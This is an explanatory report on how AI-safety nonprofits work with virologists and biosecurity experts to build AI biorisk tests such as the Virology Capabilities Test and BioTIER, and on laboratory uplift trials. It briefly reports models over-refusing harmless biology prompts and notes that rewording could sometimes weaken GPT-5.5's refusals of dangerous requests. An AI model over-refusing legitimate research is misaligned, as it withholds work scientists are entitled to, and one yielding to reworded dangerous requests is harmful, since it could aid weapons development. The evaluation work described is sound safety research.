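# Ties between AI-safety nonprofits and working virologists, chemists and biosecurity practitioners

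## The two communities and how to judge a tie between them

AI-safety nonprofits exist mainly to reduce large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. Several of them argue that AI models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. This brings them into a field where virologists, chemists, laboratory safety officers, and the officials and scholars who deal with two treaties have worked for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The two communities now write tests for AI models together, run laboratory trials, answer surveys, take advisory seats, draw on some of the same donors and meet at conferences. These ties range from paying an expert for a few hours to working partnerships.

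### The vocabulary

Biosafety is the protection of people and their surroundings from accidents with biological material. For example, a hospital laboratory may require staff to take off their gloves before they touch a door handle, and a biosafety officer checks that they do. Biosecurity is protection against people who would steal the material or misuse it on purpose, and includes measures such as a lock on the laboratory's freezer. Many organisations use "biosecurity" more broadly. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), puts natural pandemics, laboratory leaks, bioweapons and dual-use research under biosecurity.

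Knowledge or equipment is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The standard example is chlorine, which disinfects drinking water and was used as a weapon in the First World War. Jean Pascal Zanders, an independent specialist in chemical and biological disarmament, traces the diplomatic problem back about a century in the July 2025 issue of VERTIC's newsletter *Trust & Verify*. The negotiators of the 1925 Geneva Protocol realised that most toxic chemicals also had legitimate industrial uses, but they could not resolve the problem. Committees of the League of Nations later rejected lists of substances, toxicity thresholds and criteria based on chemical structure, and settled on a rule that prohibits purposes rather than substances. This rule, the general purpose criterion, is central to the modern chemical and biological weapons treaties. It suits an agreement among states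 better than it suits an AI developer, who sees a user's question but seldom the purpose behind it.

Uplift is the gain in what a person can do with AI help over what the same person could do without it. For example, if 30 of 100 first-time bakers produce an edible loaf from a printed recipe, and 45 of another 100 do so with a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers compare two groups because someone who has already tried a task is no longer a beginner, and the result depends on what the group without AI is allowed to use. In biology, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked whether a novice could use AI to perform laboratory tasks they could not otherwise perform.

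Tacit knowledge is hands-on skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. The need for it has long been the sceptics' best argument about biological weapons, because a would-be attacker can read the textbooks and still fail in the lab. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, discussed this argument in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Some tacit knowledge is bodily, such as how to hold a pipette, and he conceded that a written test cannot easily measure it. Some of it is knowing why an experiment has gone wrong, and he thinks a good test can capture a lot of that. How worrying an AI model's test score is depends heavily on which kind is the real obstacle for attackers.

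A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI models, and the human baseline is the score that people, usually experts, get on the same set. The most important example here is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety made in 2025. It has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best model of the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%.

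An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone do harm. If a museum's alarm is broken, for example, the repair firm needs to know, but the museum shouldn't make it public. Such hazards affect ties between the two communities because people who take them seriously hold back some of their results. Outsiders then have to trust whoever did the work, which is easier with a colleague than with a stranger.

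### Bodies that came to the subject through AI or extreme risk

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that aims to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI by doing research and training newcomers to the field. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is a computer scientist. The center helped make the virology test, but its list of recent research, which runs to September 2026, has no titles about biology.

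The Future of Life Institute is older and broader. Five founding members launched it in Massachusetts in May 2014, among them Jaan Tallinn, who had also founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) records that the launch panel included George Church, a biotechnology expert, and Ting Wu, a professor of genetics. Biologists were therefore involved from the start, but they have not been central to the institute's work since. Its *Our mission* lists advanced AI, militarised AI, nuclear war and new social platforms as the present focus, and bio-risk among the other topics it pursues.

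The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss extreme risks from AI. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the forum after helping FAR.AI, an AI-safety research nonprofit, develop the first dialogue, in Oxford. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* gives the history. The forum began in 2023 as a project hosted legally and financially by FAR.AI and is now an independent nonprofit, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced.

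Concordia AI, which Brian Tse founded and which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, works on AI safety and governance. Of the organizations in this group, it is the least clearly a nonprofit. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile on the site of a British AI-governance institute, and SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), from a Singapore government conference, both call it a "social enterprise", a term that describes a purpose and can apply to a company or a charity. Neither profile uses the word nonprofit. Concordia AI belongs in this group because of its mission, but its legal form remains an open question.

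A few policy groups worry about extreme or long-term risks in general and treat AI as one of them. According to its *About* page, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a think tank in Whitehall, London's government quarter, that wants Britain and the world to withstand extreme risks, including AI-engineered pandemics. Its people know how British ministries work. Its co-founder, Sophie Dannreuther, has worked across seven government departments, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*, and its chief executive, Angus Mercer, used to head external affairs at the ministry for overseas aid.

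Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva in 2021 to help international bodies deal with global catastrophic risks. BWC delegates also meet in Geneva, so the institute might have built ties with them. But Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* reports that it narrowed its focus to AI governance in 2023, and it now trains diplomats in that subject.

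David Manheim's Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), by contrast, kept both subjects. Manheim announced its launch as an Israeli nonprofit in 2022, with plans to build an academic and policy community there around catastrophic risk. Much of its effort has gone into the mathematics of AI safety, but it also works on the Biological Weapons Convention. ALTER reported that by the end of 2023 its work on the convention had almost completely stopped because the war had absorbed the government's attention, which shows that a tie running through one small organisation can stop for reasons unrelated to its merits.

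SecureBio and Active Site are specialist AI-biosecurity nonprofits, meaning biosecurity organisations with a large AI programme. SecureBio's founder, Kevin Esvelt, is a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who invented a way to spread edited genes through wild species. AIChE's *Kevin Esvelt* describes his laboratory's broad aim as mitigating catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio's stated purpose is to delay, detect and defend against pandemics, natural or engineered. In its AI work, it tests what models can do and ways to limit the danger.

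Active Site measures in real laboratories whether AI helps people do biology. It used to be called Panoplia Laboratories (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), and Built In's directory entry, *Active Site*, dates it to 2024. One of its co-founders, Alex Kleinman, previously worked on vaccines.

### The established network

The practitioner community has no headquarters or common mission statement. Most of its members work in laboratory science, biosafety, public health or weapons control. A virologist at a university or a chemist in industry may never have attended a treaty meeting, and may think about weapons only when filling in a form that covers dual-use research. Biosafety officers have professional associations and an international federation of them. A much smaller group specialises in biological and chemical weapons.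 It includes officials, university centres and older nonprofits, and it is the group that AI-safety organisations meet when they go to Geneva or to The Hague, where the OPCW is based.

John Borrie's career gives an idea of how close-knit the circle is. He was a New Zealand diplomat during the failed negotiations to give the BWC a verification system, worked on biological weapons at the International Committee of the Red Cross, took a doctorate at the University of Bradford, and later advised his country's foreign ministry on disarmament. He also co-wrote *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (2022), published by the UN's institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR). Another contributor headed the BWC's small support unit inside the UN's disarmament office from its creation in 2007. Bradford and King's College London both have long records in the field.

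VERTIC, the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, is a London charity founded in 1986 to help make, carry out and verify international agreements. According to its director for verification, Larry MacFaul, VERTIC produced the first study of how states had put the BWC into national law in 2003, found large gaps, and recruited lawyers to help fill them. The lawyers have since assisted over 150 states. VERTIC also supports the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of biological weapons, for example by helping to train the experts on the mechanism's roster.

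Former US senator Sam Nunn, media owner Ted Turner and former energy official Charles Curtis founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which they announced in January 2001 as a partner for governments in reducing nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

The network's main forum is the BWC, which had 189 member states after Kiribati joined in May 2025. Since 2023 a Working Group of member states has negotiated measures to strengthen the treaty. Outsiders can reach delegates through side events, which are talks or panels held alongside the formal meeting, often at lunchtime.

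The established network was following AI independently of the AI-safety groups and had its own, rather more measured view of AI and bioweapons. In September 2024, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, Alberto Muti of VERTIC and two colleagues criticized both "apathy and hyperbole" in the title of an article on the subject in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

### What each side can offer

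The clearest need is AI-safety groups' need for laboratory expertise. A computer scientist heads the Center for AI Safety, and the Future of Life Institute's roughly twenty staff work mostly in policy, outreach and grant-making, according to its *About us* page. Doctoral-level virologists had to write and check the questions for the virology test. Trials with real participants need still more people. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on a randomised trial (one that assigns participants to groups by chance), identifies talent, not cost, as the main obstacle to further trials, and people who can run operations as the scarcest talent. A good laboratory manager may therefore be as valuable to these groups as an eminent virologist.

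AI-safety groups also lack access to secret threat assessments. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that the closest thing to direct evidence, data on whether terrorists and other groups have tried to make biological weapons, is classified and known only to a few people in government. Outsiders can only collect hints. Moulange pointed to Jeff Alstott, formerly of the research organisation RAND, who told a Senate committee in open session that the classified record held evidence of a desire for strategic use of such weapons, but could not give details. Members of the second community differ in what they know about these threats and what they can share. An official with a security clearance may know what the AI-safety groups want to know but be unable to tell them, while a working virologist can tell them a great deal about viruses but usually knows no more than they do about terrorists.

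Standing with governments is harder to gain than either. MacFaul lists the trust of states among VERTIC's assets, a trust it earned through decades of legal help. The Future of Life Institute, by comparison, was founded in 2014 and treats bio-risk as a secondary topic.

In return, the practitioners can get money. Coefficient Giving, which also supports AI safety, has a biosecurity fund whose page, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, reports more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. But MacFaul wrote in 2025 that funding for technically minded, multilateral security work was getting worse for organisations like VERTIC, and hoped for funders "both traditional and new". So the need is real, though these sources don't show that the fund's money reaches the older bodies.

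Practitioners can also learn what AI models can now do. Moulange said that he still meets experts in biosecurity and security studies who are sure that tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier and have never heard of the Virology Capabilities Test. He is an interested party, but he blamed nobody in particular, and it is easier to judge what people have read than whether they are right. The last benefit is attention. Staff from two congressional offices came to a roundtable on AI and biology that the Federation of American Scientists, an older policy nonprofit, held with the Future of Life Institute in June 2025.

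### Four questions for any tie

Words like "partnership" and "collaboration" appear on almost every organisation's website, and they cover very different arrangements. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Who chose the research question?
2. Was the practitioner a paid contributor, a named author or a co-designer?
3. Could the practitioner change or stop the result?
4. Did the tie outlast the project?

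The choice of research question largely determines what a study can find. A group that asks whether AI helps novices will study novices. A treaty specialist who regards states as the greater danger might have asked about state programmes instead, and even a careful study of novices can't answer that question.

The practitioner's role is the easiest thing to check, since papers list their authors and often acknowledge paid help. Paying an expert for questions is proper and may be the best use of a busy virologist's time, but it shows only that the expert thought the question worth answering, not that they accept the conclusion someone later draws from the total score. A named author has staked their reputation on the conclusion, and a co-designer has also helped decide what the study would measure.

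Power over the result is the hardest to establish, because people rarely publish accounts of drafts they blocked. It counts in favour of a tie when practitioners can use it to correct errors and prevent harm. For example, a biosafety expert who can stop the release of hazardous detail improves a study. The power to bury an unwelcome finding would make the study worse, whether an expert or a funder held it.

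People may learn more from one well-run trial than from ten years of annual dinners. But lasting ties matter most when the AI-safety side wants standing with governments.

Judged by these questions, the June 2025 roundtable involved two ties of different depth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that over 50 experts attended and that the Future of Life Institute paid for both the workshop and the report. Participants read three papers beforehand, one by a member of the institute's staff and two by Federation staff. The tie between the two organisations looks fairly deep, with a shared agenda and further events to follow, including a summit planned for spring 2026. The tie to the experts was much shallower. The report gives their views without names, and the Federation chose the policy options, noting that including an option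 did not imply any participant's endorsement. Recording the event only as "50 experts" would miss the tie between the organisations and overstate the one with the experts.

### Whether the specialists count as AI-safety groups

Any judgement of the relationship between the two communities depends on which one SecureBio and Active Site belong to. There is a case for counting them as AI-safety groups. SecureBio is a member of the US government's AI Safety Consortium, works with companies that build AI models, and made its best-known test with the Center for AI Safety. MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, names Active Site's executive director and co-founder as mentors in its *Active Site* listing.

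The case against counting SecureBio as an AI-safety nonprofit depends on defining one as an organisation whose main purpose is to reduce harm from AI. SecureBio's mission is to prevent catastrophic pandemics, and it would still have reason to exist if chatbots did not exist. It looks for new pathogens in genetic data, has promoted protective equipment, and helped to start a service that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Active Site is a closer call. AI is the reason for most of its current experiments, but its method is laboratory biology and its stated subject is biological risk from new technologies in general.

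On the wide reading, AI safety organisations have working biologists on staff who choose the questions and sign the results. On the narrow reading, bodies such as the Center for AI Safety reach laboratories mostly through an intermediary, and a deep tie between a virologist and SecureBio is a tie within biosecurity. The narrow reading is more informative because it shows the intermediary's role. On either reading, SecureBio and Active Site are newer than VERTIC and NTI, and having a virologist on staff does not by itself mean that treaty officials will listen to an organisation.

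## Virologists who write and check tests for AI models

The most common tie between AI-safety nonprofits and working scientists is a small paid job. A nonprofit asks a virologist to turn a lab problem into a test question, other virologists check it, and researchers then give it to AI models. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which came out in April 2025. According to Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, the institutions behind it were SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and UFABC, a Brazilian university. SecureBio recruited the virologists and managed their work.

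### From a virology congress to an answer key

SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a staff virologist recalls that the project was hard to explain in a cold email, but that talking to dozens of people at the meeting drew a lot of interest. Candidates needed at least one year of graduate-level research, and those who joined had just under six years on average. The Center for AI Safety calls them "PhD-level virologists", which fits the average but overstates the minimum. Most were presumably closer to postdoctoral researchers than to professors, which is not a great weakness in a test of troubleshooting, since people who work at the bench every day know best how experiments fail.

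Each writer described an experimental situation, often with a photograph, and asked what had gone wrong or what to do next. SecureBio wanted questions that mattered for competent laboratory work, could not be answered by a web search, and had answers that other experts would confirm. The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and some closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous to include.

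Other virologists then reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. Non-experts tried to find the answers with web searches, and SecureBio discarded the questions they could solve. By its count, 68 experts contributed over 500 questions. It kept 322, of which 221 include an image. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott give the number of virologists as 57 in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The larger figure may include people whose questions were all dropped during review, but neither account explains the difference.

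The last step was the human baseline, for which SecureBio asked expert virologists which methods they knew best and gave each a set of questions matched to those methods. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, nobody received a question they had helped to write or review.

### Pay and credit

SecureBio set out terms for question writers in an FAQ, which describes a test of practical laboratory problems with a visual element, open to specialists with a year of graduate research. The FAQ does not name the VCT, but it almost certainly belongs to the same project or a closely related one.

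SecureBio paid for each completed question and set no minimum. It also offered contributors $200 for each new specialist they recommended who supplied at least five questions good enough to keep. The document gives no price per question, but a later advertisement, SecureBio's *Plant Biology / Pathology Methods Consultants (part-time)*, offers graduate students and postdocs payment by the task that typically works out at $80 to $150 an hour, so writing questions probably paid well compared with a doctoral stipend. Some universities and companies forbid paid work on the side. SecureBio advised people affected to read the fine print, which often contains exemptions, and offered to discuss another form of acknowledgement if they could not take money.

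Contributors could remain anonymous or be named in the paper's acknowledgements. SecureBio would consider co-authorship only for people who engaged extensively with the project beyond submitting and reviewing questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a later SecureBio paper, cites the VCT study under nine authors' names. At least seven of the nine have published as staff or affiliates of SecureBio or the Center for AI Safety. At least 48 of the 57 virologists were therefore not authors.

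This was not exploitation, because the terms were clear in advance and writing several questions is a much smaller contribution than designing a study. But citing "57 expert virologists" beside an alarming conclusion does not show that all 57 endorse it. Some may agree with it entirely, while others may have enjoyed the puzzle, needed the money, or wanted to see whether a chatbot could solve a problem that had taken them a month.

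SecureBio also told contributors that the test was mainly for governments and non-governmental organisations, that it was not training material for AI models, and that the underlying data would be kept separate from the AI companies. These assurances matter because virologists lose track of a question almost as soon as they sell it. Writers had to draft their questions without AI tools, partly to prevent the models from learning them.

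### What the experts and the models scored

The experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, with access to the internet, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. A fairer comparison is between o3 and each expert on that expert's own questions, where o3 did better than 94% of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott place it in the 95th percentile, which is the same finding within rounding. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the test was published, also did better than the median expert.

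An average of 22.1% seems very low for specialists working in their own fields, and the scoring may be part of the reason. SecureBio's question-and-answer tests include a multiple-response format, in which the answerer has to select every correct option, so someone who understands most of a problem can still get it wrong. SecureBio's own explanation is that the answer key records a solution a few virologists agreed on, which a single virologist often fails to reach alone. Models have learned from papers, forums and patents across the whole field, so they may reproduce the consensus better than any one virologist.

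A sceptic could reply that the answer keys are simply unreliable, and SecureBio did notice a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with them. That cannot be the whole story, though. If the keys mostly recorded the habits of particular laboratories, it is hard to see why models from several companies would match them more often than specialists do. The more serious problem is that virologists do not normally work alone. They show a colleague the picture and ask what went wrong, as SecureBio's own virologist remembers doing throughout a doctorate. A group of experts is therefore the natural comparison. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) recorded a grant of $37,000 for a study of how such a group performs on the VCT. (Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving.)

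Models have moved further ahead since. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. Among the models SecureBio had evaluated, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. These models still miss nearly half of the questions, so the test can measure further improvement, but the human baseline is now of little use to SecureBio for distinguishing between leading models.

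SecureBio has responded partly by looking for rarer expertise. Its World Class Bio test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it. A project that once needed dozens of competent bench virologists now needs a few eminent specialists with very little spare time. At some point, their agreement may no longer reliably show which answer is right.

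After the VCT was complete, SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had contributed to it whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive in the lab. Almost all expected large gains, but none said they were using such models in their work. These were informal questions to a small group, and their habits may well have changed since, but at the time SecureBio evidently knew more than they did about what AI could do.

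### Three other tests and the people who wrote them

Li, Pan and colleagues published a predecessor to the VCT in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost over $200,000 to develop. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI led the consortium behind it, which included SecureBio, MIT and other universities. Researchers could use the questions to measure a model's hazardous knowledge and to check whether unlearning, which tries to remove such knowledge from a trained model, had worked.

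The consortium's academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might use AI, then wrote questions about knowledge closely related to the dangerous parts. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Because the consortium intended to publish the whole set, it immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material. The consortium removed 122 biosecurity questions in this way and kept them as a private set. The paper has more than fifty authors, including SecureBio's Kevin Esvelt, so a larger share of the people involved are named than with the VCT, although the list does not separate question writers from programmers.

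The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test follows the VCT's design but concentrates on a few human pathogens. SecureBio says "a panel of experts" identified these pathogens as especially worrying for misuse. Its description of the test does not name the panel or identify who wrote the questions. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, above every expert who took the test. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a summary of the SecureBio AI team's year, lists the test among those that are not public. There are good grounds for keeping such a test secret, but doing so removes the easiest way to judge the tie, which is to see who took part.

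BioTIER, from July 2026, uses 542 prompts to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones. Fifteen experts with doctorates in virology, microbiology, biosecurity and related subjects wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt needed agreement after three rounds of expert review. Marshall and colleagues thank the group without naming its members. Seven of the paper's nine authors, all of them at SecureBio, also wrote or edited prompts. If those seven count among the fifteen, about eight outside experts contributed.

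| Test | What it measures | Who wrote it | How the practitioners appear | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (2024) | Hazardous knowledge | Academics and technical consultants | Many named authors; outside experts consulted | Anyone |
| Virology Capabilities Test (2025) | Troubleshooting in virology | 57 or 68 virologists | Mostly paid contributors, anonymous or acknowledged | Vetted organisations |
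| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting with high-concern pathogens | Not stated | An unnamed panel chose the pathogens | Not public |
| BioTIER (2026) | Refusing and answering | 15 experts with doctorates | Thanked anonymously; some may be authors | Vetted organisations |

BioTIER gives practitioners the most important role of the four, because they help to decide what other scientists may ask. It sorts biology into a narrow top tier that models should refuse to discuss with almost anyone, a middle tier of dual-use research that should be open to verified scientists, and a broad remainder that models should always answer questions about. Its named partners in developing the tiers were the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at MIT. Most of these are policy or biosecurity bodies, though working virologists have at least as much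 at stake. Of 52 models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the prompts it should refuse, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, refused 5.6% of the prompts it should refuse. A virologist with a routine question is likely to notice when a model is over-cautious. According to the paper, experts have to use subjective judgement to decide which side of the line a prompt falls on.

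### What a high score can show

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. They found that benchmarks made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The public benchmarks that appeared most often were the VCT, WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench, a general test of biology research skills.

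They mainly argue that a model that does badly on a test of this kind probably adds little danger, but that a good result is ambiguous because tests nearly always leave out much of what makes real work difficult. On this view, the tests are more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it. By the summer of 2025, most could no longer rule it out, because models had reached the ceiling on most public biology benchmarks. The VCT was the exception among the three.

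Ho and Berg rated the VCT well above WMDP because its questions deal with practical problems that virologists meet but seldom write down, whereas many WMDP questions seemed to them like a science quiz. Such questions are the benefit of recruiting working virologists. But a written test cannot measure hands-on skill or access to a suitable laboratory and its supplies, both of which a person would need to make a weapon. Ho and Berg did not treat either obstacle as decisive. They observed that expert virologists do not centre their discussions of risk on hands-on skill, and that a fair number of people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that nobody could rule it out, and that Anthropic had therefore been largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Claude Opus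 4 in May 2025.

Seth Donoughe, Jasper Götting, Lennart Justen and Pedro Medeiros, who co-wrote the VCT, gave its critics Ho and Berg feedback on their article. SecureBio had already conceded in its own account that the VCT does not measure hazard as such, because its methods are all standard and scientists use them daily for good purposes. It also partly accepted the objection that only an expert could ask such detailed questions. It replied that manuals, tutorials and the AI models themselves can carry a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers exactly the problems on which people get stuck. That is plausible, but no beginner took the test to see how far a model would take them. SecureBio said that studies in real laboratories would follow. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on FAR.AI's site, a SecureBio researcher called the VCT "pretty limited"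 because it covers only a single exchange between a user and a model, and described newer tests in which models carry out tasks.

On the Center for AI Safety's side of the partnership, Hendrycks and Hiscott went further. They reasoned that a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had the skills for an attack, that models could spread those skills to hundreds of millions of people, and that the probability of a deliberate release therefore rises by orders of magnitude. They wrote that "we have now demonstrated that LLMs amplify biorisk". Their argument is weak because it assumes that a person with access to a model has a virologist's skill. The VCT compared models with virologists and did not measure what anyone could do with a model's help. Marshall and colleagues reviewed a later laboratory trial with novices and reported no statistically significant overall benefit from mid-2025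 models, though they found some signs of benefit on individual steps. They described an important gap between benchmark knowledge and laboratory capability. Hendrycks was also a senior author of the WMDP paper, which said that a high score doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe. The VCT is a harder and more practical test than WMDP, and its results justified more concern, but the same caution applies to it.

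Two organisations named on the same test drew conclusions of quite different strength from it. The virologists who wrote the questions had no part in choosing between those conclusions.

### How the questions reach AI companies

VCT's makers, who had collected questions from several dozen virologists, sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication. Chow reports that OpenAI added new protections against biological misuse to the models it released that month. Anthropic included VCT scores in the documents that accompany its models but proposed no specific measures. Google declined to comment. The Center for AI Safety wrote that xAI, Elon Musk's company, had added new safeguards to its systems because of the paper, but Chow reports only that xAI acknowledged the paper in a risk framework and said it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards.

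These tests have also become part of routine testing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the VCT as an updated version of a virology test that OpenAI already used as standard. They also had SecureBio run the VCT and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test on an OpenAI model. Newer companies use the tests too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers the company's first open-weight model and uses the text-only part of the VCT together with the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It gives the full VCT as 279 questions and the expert average as 21.1%. The set seems to have shrunk since 2025, so scores from different versions may not be closely comparable.

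SecureBio often runs the tests itself before a model's release, and the virologists who write questions for the VCT do not see this work. It had access to GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's filters on biological content switched off. That access is essential because a refusal shows that a safeguard works but not what the model knows. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and 36 years of combined laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with GPT-5.5. They found that it usually steered dangerous requests toward general advice, that rewording could sometimes weaken its refusals, and that it could still help an expert plan.

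AI companies help pay for this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies founded, supported the VCT through its AI Safety Fund, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. Several AI firms helped fund the development of BioTIER, as did Coefficient Giving and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no say in the prompts, the method or the manuscript.

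SecureBio has published rules to protect its independence. For some assessments it asks companies to cover its costs, but it never accepts money that depends on the result. Companies may not train models on any part of the tests. SecureBio also keeps a private set of questions and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the ones that others have seen. This is a sensible precaution because it couldn't detect a leak from a contract alone. Before publication, a company may read SecureBio's report and ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings.

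These rules answer one of Ho and Berg's complaints, that much of what companies report about their own tests is too vague to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, for example, the threshold for serious concern was five times a baseline of 25%, which would mean a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. When an outside body gives every model the same questions, the scores can be compared. In June 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard with more than three years of scores for models from nine companies.

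Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, responded to the results by telling Chow that many more people with much less training would become able to manipulate viruses. He also saw benefits for scientists in countries that lack specialists. He thought self-regulation was not enough and wanted the law to require an evaluation of each new model before release. Inglesby is a practitioner who had worked on epidemics long before chatbots, so his response carries some weight, but he was commenting on a finished study that he had not helped to shape.

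### Who decides, and what lasts

SecureBio and its partners decided that the VCT would test whether models can troubleshoot as well as experts. The virologists chose the problems, which are a large part of the substance in a test of unwritten knowledge. If they had also chosen the research question, they might have asked something else. For example, those who expected large productivity gains might have asked how much models speed up legitimate research.

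Most of the virologists who worked on the VCT were paid contributors. Some of the test's makers are also scientists by training, and the person who wrote SecureBio's account of it is a virologist. The distinction is therefore between virologists who joined an organisation and those who sold it some questions, rather than between biologists and computer scientists.

Reviewers had power over individual questions. More than a third of submitted questions were rejected during checking, and WMDP's experts could remove a question by flagging it. The writers had no comparable power over the conclusions. Under their terms, SecureBio alone decided whether to publish all or part of the test, and the writers were not offered a chance to read the findings in advance, as the companies being assessed are.

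The questions have stayed in use after the work on them ended, so a virologist who spent an afternoon on one in 2024 may have helped assess a model in late 2026 without ever hearing about it. Still, some ties deepened. Medeiros, who holds a post at UFABC, was an author of the VCT, then became the second author of BioTIER and one of two people who coordinated its experts. SecureBio's AI team tripled in size during 2025 and added expertise in virology and other fields. Jobs and continuing roles like these seem far more likely to give practitioners influence than a larger number of paid questions would.

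AI companies can also recruit scientists without a nonprofit. OpenAI now invites scientists with doctorates to apply directly to help build its life-science tests. The work may look much the same to the scientist, but the company chooses the questions and holds the results. SecureBio promised its contributors that it would keep the data separate from the developers, and scientists who work directly with a company get no equivalent promise.

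## Laboratory and novice trials of AI help

Laboratory trials with novices require biosafety staff, ethics reviewers, graders and a building, and AI specialists and biologists have to agree on the design before the work starts. The trials therefore create closer ties than paying virologists to write test questions, which a virologist can do alone. They also measure uplift directly, which the Virology Capabilities Test did not do.

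### What a bench trial needs

Work with human cells usually requires a biosafety level 2 laboratory, for moderately hazardous material. A biosafety committee has to approve the plan, an ethics board has to approve the treatment of participants, and somebody has to watch beginners, who may not know what they are handling. After running a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government facility, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ranked safety first among the qualities of a good trial task in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They advised avoiding hazardous materials and any task that a likely mistake could make hazardous. They also wanted constant observation and formal ethics review, even where the law does not require it, because review gives this research legitimacy.

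These precautions make trials harder to design. Researchers need a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one and is difficult enough for AI help to make a noticeable difference. Choosing one takes bench experience, and experienced people can still choose badly. The Los Alamos group concluded that its task was too easy because volunteers without AI mostly managed it, although specialists had helped those who got stuck.

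Instructors in a trial should not correct participants as they would students in a laboratory course, because good instruction would mask any difference the chatbot makes. Staff can teach participants to work safely but then have to leave the biology to them. The people who grade the results should not know which participants had AI, in case they expect more of those participants, so a trial needs extra staff to carry samples from participants to graders.

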